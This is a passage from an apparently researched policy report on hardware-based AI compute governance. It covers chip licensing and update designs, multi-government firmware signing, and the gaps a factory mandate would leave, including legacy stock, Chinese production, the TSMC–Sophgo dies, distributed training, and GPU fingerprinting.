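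Licences that last three months give an owner up to three months to ignore a new rule. Shorter licences shorten this period but create more work, especially at isolated sites. These sites could receive licences through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in one direction only. This would work for Petrie's firmware licences, which need nothing from the chip beyond an identifier the regulator already has, but not for the main off-switch design, because each block has to send out a random number first.

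If two rival states agree on a stricter rule and one updates its chips immediately, the other can delay and be the only one still able to break the rule. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes this as a weakness of any system that prevents rollback but lets owners decide when to update.

### What exists in 2026

Signed firmware, rollback protection and attestation are commercially available, but most of the rest of the three designs has not been built. The flexHEG work has produced a prototype external sensor that measures a chip's power use in detail, which could help show what kind of work the chip is doing. This is still far from an enclosed processor that controls an accelerator. *Embedded Off-Switches* reports no manufactured chip or test circuit.

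Ansari, writing in April 2026, rates both off-switches and flexHEG as needing research, and rates control by several governments lower, as speculative. He notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much a guarantee processor would slow a chip by handling all its traffic.

Offline licensing in firmware should be the closest to deployment, because the H100 already has the parts it needs. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a first version would take three months and a sturdier one six, but noted that he couldn't see the chips' internal designs. No manufacturer has announced one since. The lack of a customer is probably as much a reason for the delay as the engineering, because a chipmaker gains little from limiting its own product unless a government offers something in return.

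In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that one version of flexHEG could be designed and tested in under two years, then added to existing chips. In 2025 *Technical Options* estimated that deploying flexHEG would take two to four years if integration proved easy. Neither forecast included time for governments to agree on what to build.

Features fixed in the chip have a stricter deadline than those firmware can change. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting AI systems, tells organisations to approach chipmakers while an accelerator's architecture is still under discussion, because security hardware takes years to develop.

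### Rules that somebody can change

A treaty might cap training runs at 10²⁶ operations in 2028. If better methods later produced the same capability with a tenth of the computing, the cap would have to drop to 10²⁵ to serve the same purpose. A firmware update could lower the cap, but not if it was fixed in the chip. However, whoever signed the update could also set the cap so low that a rival's data centres became useless.

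David Dalrymple, who conceived flexHEG, wanted to avoid this dilemma by permanently restricting what updates could do. An update could change a limit but could never, for instance, make a chip report its location. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that this was probably infeasible in early versions. The chip would need a permanent layer of code that could recognise a forbidden update. Engineers would have to define "backdoor" or "kill switch" precisely enough for a machine to detect one, and write the layer almost perfectly the first time because, like other fixed rules, it could not be corrected later.

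A simpler version is a baseline, a short set of permissions that no update can remove. If the main rules expired, the chip would still run small jobs. For example, it might work normally in a cluster too small to train a dangerous model. The proposal compares this baseline to a bill of rights. The baseline would greatly reduce the damage if signers quarrelled and let the rules lapse, but the limit on cluster size would be a guess about future AI. If the limit is too high, an evader could let the rules expire and train a dangerous model within the baseline. If it is too low, letting the rules expire would almost amount to switching the chips off. Once the chips are sold, nobody can make owners accept a correction.

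Another option is to let a chip's rules become looser but never stricter. Buyers would then know the strictest rules they could ever face. Governments might accept this after a serious accident, when they wanted to start with a near-ban and relax it as they learned more. It would work poorly today, because chips sold with few restrictions could never gain more.

States could also bind themselves through what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment. The owner accepts a set of rules for a fixed period and can't remove them before it ends, and others can verify this remotely. Two rivals might each commit their data centres for a year and agree to renew three months before the end. If one missed the renewal, the other would have three months' warning. No outside body could impose new rules on either, but the arrangement would bind only those willing to keep renewing.

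### A fixed identity with rules that several parties sign

One compromise is to fix in hardware only the parts that identify the chip and check signatures, and to set every limit on the chip's use through firmware updates that several governments have to sign. The chip's identity rarely needs to change when policy does. The governments could correct a mistaken rule with an update, and no single government could change the rules alone.

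The list of signers becomes the weak point. In the basic flexHEG arrangement, someone loads the approving states' public keys into the guarantee processor when the device is assembled. A packager who loaded the wrong keys would give control to someone else, so a factory mandate would have to cover this step. An attestation report could list the keys, so any of the states could check them on any chip.

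The list of signers can't be entirely permanent, because a signer may lose its key or leave the agreement. *Technical Options* would let updates change who approves later ones. But if any three of five states could approve any update, three of them could sign one that removed the other two, and then control the chips alone. Requiring all five to agree to a change of membership would prevent this, but a state whose key had been stolen could then block its own replacement. Requiring four of five for membership changes and three for ordinary repairs seems a reasonable compromise, though four states could still expel the fifth.

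Before signing firmware, a government would also want to read the source code and confirm for itself that the code produces that firmware. This is realistic for a small open-source processor but much less so for all of NVIDIA's firmware, which is mostly closed. A rule running inside NVIDIA's firmware could also stop working because of a change elsewhere in it.

This makes the compromise hard to apply to chips already sold. NVIDIA could publish firmware that rejected later updates unless several governments had signed them. But the layers beneath that firmware would still accept NVIDIA's signature alone, so NVIDIA might bypass the new requirement, by choice or under a court order. To make the arrangement binding, the permanent start-up code or a separate processor would have to require the other signatures too, which is possible only with a new chip or an added component.

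The safest features to fix in the chip under a first mandate are probably a device key, a short signature check that accepts more than one signer, and a rollback counter with plenty of spare fuses. Rules on use could be added later or not at all. Petrie and colleagues suggest that early flexHEG devices do best without forced updates, so that owners can decline new rules and the chips prove only which rules they run.

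## Which chips a factory mandate would miss

A mandate's coverage is the share of the world's relevant computing power that carries the required feature. A factory mandate would miss chips sold before the rule took effect, chips from factories outside the rule, chips that a customer ordered under false pretences, and chips too small or slow to meet the rule's definition.

### Chips already sold

The 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite from Epoch AI are probably a measure of computing power, not the number of chips. Epoch's newsletter article *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second with the H100's number.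 A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, and an NVIDIA A100, the generation before the H100, as about a third of one. Inspectors visit physical chips, so any estimate of their workload that treats 20.2 million as the number of chips is only approximate.

The total has also grown since then. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, computing capacity grew 2.6 times in the latest year, and the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total grew 2.5 times a year, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

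This growth helps a factory mandate. Suppose the stock is *S* on the day every factory starts to comply, that it multiplies by *g* each year, and that no chip ever retires. After *t* years the stock is *S* × *g*^*t*, and *S* of it is still old, so the old share is

*S* / (*S* × *g*^*t*) = *g*^−*t*.

If the total stock grows by a factor of 2.5 each year (*g* = 2.5), old chips make up 40 per cent of it after one year and 2.6 per cent after four. Epoch AI also gives a faster figure of 3.3 times a year, the stock's average growth since 2022. That average includes 2023, when quarterly additions were growing about six times a year, according to Epoch AI.

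Sales could also stop growing. When a stock multiplies by 2.5 a year, 60 per cent of it is less than a year old. If companies then kept selling that amount every year, the old share after *t* years would be 1 / (1 + 0.6*t*).

| Years after all factories comply | Old share if the stock grows 2.5 times a year | Old share if it grows 3.3 times a year | Old share if yearly sales stay flat |
|---|---|---|---|
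| 1 | 40% | 30% | 63% |
| 2 | 16% | 9% | 45% |
| 3 | 6% | 3% | 36% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 0.8% | 29% |

The last column is relevant to treaties because two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include caps on chip production. If a cap worked, it would also keep the old chips important for longer.

The formula optimistically assumes that factories switch at once. Epoch AI finds that an NVIDIA generation falls below half of the company's cumulative computing power about four years after its introduction. NVIDIA has usually introduced a new generation about every two years, so a feature that arrived with one would have needed roughly two years to reach half the stock. With an immediate switch, it would have taken ten months at the growth rate Epoch gives for that longer period, 2.3 times a year. The feature would have spread more slowly because customers kept buying the older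 model. A mandate could forbid this, but only by stopping production lines that were already running.

Retirements reduce the number of old chips, but Epoch does not subtract them from its totals because AI hardware lasts several years and many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. Citations in research papers give some support for this. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 15,327 for the A100, almost the same as a year earlier, and 9,823 for the newer H100 and H200 together.

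### How long the feature would take to arrive

If a mandate required a new feature, someone would also have to develop it first. In their CNAS report, Aarne, Fist and Withers allow 18 months to four years for development and about four more years for the feature to spread. If a government decided on the mandate at the start of 2027, coverage would become nearly complete between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

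The stock of chips without the feature would keep growing while the feature was being developed. If it grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, 50 million H100-equivalents would become about 200 million in 18 months and nearly two billion in four years, which is a reason to doubt that such growth could last that long. A longer wait would leave more old chips in the stock, but it would not change how quickly their share falls once compliant chips are on sale.

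The number of uncovered chips may matter more than their share of the stock. If compliant production had started at the end of 2026 and the stock kept growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, coverage would pass 97 per cent in four years. The uncovered 2.6 per cent would still be the original 50 million H100-equivalents. Shavit's example of a large training run needs 49,000 H100s for a month, so the uncovered chips would be enough for about 1,000 such runs at once.

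A mandate could avoid the development time by requiring only features that current chips have. An attestation mandate, for example, would need almost no development for NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators. It would also leave fewer old chips without the feature, because chips sold in the last two years make up most of the world's stock.

### Chips from Chinese factories

A rule that bound TSMC, Samsung and Intel would not bind SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes chips for Huawei. Huawei designs the Ascend series, China's leading AI accelerators. The United States has kept SMIC from buying extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so SMIC makes its most advanced chips with older equipment, in more steps and apparently with more defects.

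Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. Epoch estimates that Huawei sold 100,000 Ascend 910B chips and 12,500 of the more powerful 910C in each of the first three quarters of 2024. The three-quarter total is equivalent to about 135,000 H100s, or 7 per cent of the H100s and H200s that NVIDIA sold over the same period. Epoch calls its ranges for Huawei "relatively unprincipled" because it has no revenue figures to work from. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make as many as 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026.

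These figures are hard to reconcile. Some count dies and others count finished chips, and a 910C contains two dies. Some of Huawei's earlier chips also contained dies from TSMC. Kessler was defending export controls, and Huawei had reasons to publicise ambitious plans. Epoch's sales data leave out smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon.

Even the highest figure is small by world standards. If Huawei made 1.6 million dies in 2026 and used them all in 910Cs, it would have 800,000 chips, equal to about 620,000 H100s by Epoch's conversion. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, equal to two million H100s. Epoch estimates that a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. But 620,000 H100-equivalents would still be enough for about a dozen training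 runs of the size in Shavit's example.

Operations per second may overstate how useful the Chinese chips are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that this measure leaves out memory bandwidth, memory capacity and software, which also matter.

Memory may limit Chinese production more than SMIC does. The three companies that make high-bandwidth memory at scale are in South Korea and the United States, and the United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024. Huawei stockpiled it before then and has since announced its own version, while the Chinese memory maker CXMT is working on another. Outsiders don't know how much of the stockpile is left or how well the new memory works. Packaging is less of an obstacle because two of the world's largest chip packagers, JCET and Tongfu, are Chinese.

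China's total computing power is uncertain for the same reasons. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts Chinese companies' share of the world's stock at about 5.5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch's newer estimate, based on customs records and domestic production, is that about 10 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China. The two figures measure different things, so the share of the world's stock that a Western mandate could not reach might differ by a factor of almost two, depending on which is used.

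### The dies TSMC made for Sophgo

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei Ascend 910B. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of US sanctions. The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese designer linked to the bitcoin-mining machine maker Bitmain. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, and the United States put Sophgo on its trade blacklist in January 2025.

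The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, put the figure at nearly three million. Two million dies would be enough for two million 910Bs, equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. The largest known gap in the export controls on AI chips was therefore at TSMC, the manufacturer a mandate would depend on most.

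A factory mandate might not have stopped these orders. TSMC could have counted every die accurately and reported Sophgo as the first buyer. As the designer, Sophgo would have supplied the test program and controlled the certificates, so it could have vouched for device keys in chips meant for Huawei. The records would have looked normal until somebody tried to find the chips. A company other than TSMC also appears to have joined the dies to memory, and if that packager was uncertified, the final test would have fallen outside the rule.

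An accurate registry would still have helped later. Inspectors could have asked Sophgo to produce a random sample of its two million chips, and Sophgo could have produced few of them. TechInsights needed only one processor to discover the connection, because all dies of the same design share the same circuits.

### A rule that has factories count transistors

The US rule that followed is the nearest working example of factory certification. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025, and it places the burden of proof on foundries and packagers. As first written, it works like this:

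1. When a foundry or packager ships a logic chip made with a 16-nanometre or finer process, the government presumes that the chip is a restricted data-centre AI chip. Shipping a restricted chip to China requires a licence.
2. The presumption falls away if the designer is on a list of approved companies, such as NVIDIA or AMD. It also falls away for "authorized" designers, with headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries and no parent company in China. The foundry has to collect identity details from authorised designers and report on their orders to the government.
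3. For any other designer, the foundry can package the chip itself, outside China, and confirm that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
4. An independent packager can give the same confirmation if it is on the government's list of approved packagers. From 2027, it can also clear somewhat larger packages if they contain no high-bandwidth memory.
5. If none of these applies, the presumption stands.

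The company calculates a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process fits into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies in the package. On a process that fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, a die of 600 square millimetres counts as 54 billion transistors and is over the limit. A die of 300 square millimetres counts as 27 billion and is under the limit, but two such dies in one package are over it. The confirmation therefore has to come from whoever packages the chip.

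This rule would have made it harder for Sophgo to get a large die made. As a Chinese company, Sophgo would not have been an authorised designer, and a die like Huawei's would probably have exceeded 30 billion transistors, so TSMC would have needed a licence to make it. A front company in Taiwan with hidden Chinese owners might still have passed as an authorised designer, depending on how well the foundry checked its customers.

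Commerce has kept this approach but changed the details. The original rule treated designers in friendly countries as authorised only until April 2026 unless they had applied for approval. The November 2026 rule on foundries and packagers still depends on whether the designer counts as approved or authorised.

A factory can credibly certify a chip's transistor count because a packager can measure the die, and an inspector can repeat the measurement with an ordinary X-ray or by opening one package. Neither needs to understand the circuits. But the count confirms only that a package is too small to be a leading AI chip, while a mandate would require factories to confirm that a large package contains a working verification feature. The transistor rule also lets NVIDIA's chips through because of who designed them, whereas a mandate would apply to those chips first.

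### Chips below the definition

Any mandate has to define an AI accelerator, and companies can design chips that fall just outside the definition. In October 2022 the United States restricted chips partly by how fast they could exchange data with other chips. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links, and had sold about 237,000 of them by the end of 2023, according to Epoch's data. The government then tightened the rule, and NVIDIA made an even slower chip, the H20, for China. It sold about 963,000 H20s in 2024, equivalent in computing power to about 144,000 H100s.

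A mandate based on transistor count would have covered the H20, because NVIDIA made it from the H100's die with much of the circuitry switched off. A threshold based on computing speed would count only the circuitry that still works. Transistor count is therefore the safer test for a factory mandate, although it would also cover some large chips that have nothing to do with AI.

Gaming cards are harder to classify. US export rules score a chip by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, and the strictest controls begin at 4,800. The H100 scores about 15,800, while NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card, scores about 5,300. After the rules restricted the 4090, NVIDIA released a version for China, the 4090 D, that scores about 4,700.

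The RTX 4090 shares its die design with the L40, an NVIDIA data-centre card, so TSMC can't tell from the wafer whether a die will end up in a games computer. If the rule covered only data-centre products, the designer or the packager would have to identify the dies meant for them. If it covered every die of that design, millions of gamers would own registered chips. Researchers also use the RTX 4090 for AI. Air Street Press counts 6,557 citations of it in research papers, 9 per cent more than a year earlier.

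Older chips can do the same calculations as new ones, but they cost more to run. According to Epoch, an A100 uses about 1.8 times as much power as an H100 for the same amount of computing. Companies will prefer new chips to save on electricity, but a government hiding an AI programme may accept the higher cost.

### Many small groups of old and new chips

In the past, a buyer with a few thousand old chips in different buildings could not have trained a leading model, because the chips had to exchange huge amounts of data. Newer methods reduce this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, compresses the resulting changes, and shares them with the other sites. The sites average the changes and continue training.

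Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated training runs spread across many small sites. He assumed that each site had a home-quality internet connection and at most the computing power of 16 H100s, the limit for unmonitored chips in the treaty draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. Training could take up to about two years. Under these conditions, a run of 10²⁵ operations would need 34 sites and about $31 million of hardware, roughly three times the cost of doing it in one place. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 4,700 sites and $3.8 billion.

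Rahman found that the best hardware was often the A100, because it is cheap, common and has a lot of memory for its speed. He estimates that 625 sites with 50 A100s each could match the training computation of Llama 3.1-405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024. Those 31,250 chips would be about 3.5 per cent of the roughly 900,000 A100s sold in 2022 and 2023, according to Epoch, which does not separate out the higher-memory version that Rahman's calculation requires. Training across scattered sites wastes much of the computation, and Rahman estimates that the resulting model would be only as good as one trained in a single place with about a third as much.

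Old and new chips can also be used in the same training run. Rahman cites experiments from 2023 and 2026 in which mixing types of hardware did not make the model worse. A developer could therefore declare its new chips, let inspectors monitor them, and add unregistered older chips to exceed a limit on training. A registry would show only the declared part of the computation. In the cases Rahman simulated, mixed hardware did no better than a single type, so the advantage of mixing is that a developer can use whatever chips are available.

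These results are extrapolations. The largest real run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a twentieth of 10²⁵, and Rahman's efficiency figures come from experiments with far smaller models and fewer sites. He also assumes that the developer has enough training data and can keep hundreds of sites secret for up to two years, though any technician who installs the hardware could report them.

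Rahman proposes to fix this by defining a reportable group of chips by memory as well as computing power. Fifty A100s have about the same computing power as 16 H100s, but 4,000 gigabytes of memory instead of 1,280. If the limit were 1,280 gigabytes, a site would have to use fewer A100s or register. He estimates that this would raise the cost of a secret 10²⁵ run by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. A factory mandate could similarly set thresholds for both memory and transistors.

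### Registering the old stock

Most of the existing chips belong to a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A government could ask them for inventories and check a sample. NVIDIA and other designers could compare the inventories with their sales records. This would be better evidence than outside estimates, since most of Epoch's individual figures have a range of about a factor of two.

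The rest would be harder to register. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million that Epoch could not assign to a named company, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If this million is also measured in H100-equivalents, it could support about 20 training runs like Shavit's at once. Sales records may not help much, because the first buyer is often a server maker and smuggled chips have since gone elsewhere.

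Smaller undeclared sites are harder to find from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. They conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes the 49,000 in Shavit's example.

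An amnesty might get some of these chips registered. Owners who registered by a deadline could keep using their chips, while any unregistered chip found later would be illegal whatever its history. That would give honest owners a reason to come forward but do little to persuade those who had bought chips in order to hide them.

### Fingerprinting chips that have no key

Many old chips have no device key that a regulator could use, but small manufacturing differences might identify them. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tested a program that runs one thread on each of a GPU's processing units. In each round, the threads race to add one to a shared counter, and each records the number it sees. The order in which the units reach the counter varies slightly from chip to chip, so the recorded numbers serve as a fingerprint.

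To stop an owner from replaying an old fingerprint, Tee and Happel start each run from a seed, a random number that determines which threads compete and how long each one waits. A different seed gives a different fingerprint. The regulator has to record the chip's fingerprints for many seeds beforehand, then use each seed only once.

Researchers tested chip identification on 24 rented H200 GPUs, running each of two seeds ten times on every chip. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the register and the other two as later checks. A single check matched the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and taking the better match of two runs identified every chip. With so few chips, that perfect score is still consistent with a true rate as low as 98.5 per cent. At that rate, each round of checks on a registry of a million chips would raise 15,000 false alarms.

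Registration also takes time. Each run lasts about 2.9 seconds, so the eight runs for one seed take 23 seconds. A regulator who wanted to check a chip every week for five years would need 260 seeds, or about an hour and 40 minutes of measurements per chip. Registering enough seeds for daily checks would take nearly 12 hours. Somebody has to supervise the measurements, because an owner could otherwise register one chip as another.

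The program is too slow to be a good location check. If an owner found a way to finish one per cent faster, perhaps by overclocking the chip, the 29 milliseconds gained would hide a move of about 2,900 kilometres, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel list overclocking and simulation of the chip among the threats they have not ruled out. They also have not tested whether the fingerprint survives transport, heat or years of use. They suggest keeping several fingerprinting programs, some of them secret, so that an owner could not prepare for all of them.

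Evidence from other chips is encouraging but limited. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compares two L40 cards with almost identical average memory delays, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles. The pattern of delays across each card's processing units distinguished the two every time. Alpay and Alpay found that such patterns barely changed on two Blackwell GPUs under heavy load, but the GPUs were different products, so, as they acknowledge, the result does not show whether two chips of the same model would differ. Each experiment used only two chips, and neither included the A100, for which a method without keys would be most useful.

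Fingerprinting could help a regulator recognise a chip it had already registered, including one that came back under a new serial number, but it can't find a chip that nobody has declared.

### Adding the feature to old chips

A firmware update is the quickest way to add a function to existing chips, but only if their hardware supports it. The H100 appears to have the parts needed for licensing. Epoch estimates that NVIDIA chips provide over 60 per cent of all AI computing power, and Hopper and Blackwell chips make up most of that share. A signed update from NVIDIA might therefore reach around half of the world's capacity, though owners would still have to install it.

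According to TechInformed, which cites Reuters, NVIDIA planned to offer its location feature first on Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation than the previous two generations, and was still exploring options for older hardware. Rahman expects that many chips now in use will never gain governance features because they lack the necessary firmware, and he thinks this gap will last as long as the chips do.

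The alternative is a separate device, such as the guarantee processor that Scher and Thiergart thought could be ready to retrofit in under two years. At current growth, the stock of chips would be about six times larger after two years. Visiting 50 million chips to fit or check the devices would also take 50,000 inspector-years, if an inspector could handle 1,000 modules a year, the rate Shavit assumed for inspections.

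Large owners could install the modules themselves and let inspectors check a random sample, which would greatly reduce the number of visits. Each module would still have to stay attached to its accelerator. Retrofitting therefore suits chips in large, declared data centres, where inspectors could also count them, and does least for hidden chips.

### Certifying more factories

Governments could also extend the mandate to more factories. Samsung and Intel would be easy to add because they want American and allied customers. SMIC would be harder to include. Under a treaty that included China, Chinese or international inspectors could certify SMIC's output, but the United States would have reason to doubt Chinese inspectors, and China might refuse international ones. Without such a treaty, other countries could ban imports of uncertified accelerators, but a ban would not affect chips used within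 China, where most of Huawei's go.

A threshold of about 16 nanometres, like the one in the US transistor rule, would cover the chips that matter most at present. Extending the mandate to older processes would bring in many more factories but little extra computing power. Governments would have to revise the threshold if better methods let developers train capable models with less computing power.

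Memory makers are a more useful addition. An H100 carries five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a million unrecorded H100s would use five million stacks. If SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron reported their shipments, a regulator could compare them with the number of recorded accelerators and would notice a gap that size, even if a foundry or designer had hidden the chips. The check would weaken as CXMT and Huawei made more memory.
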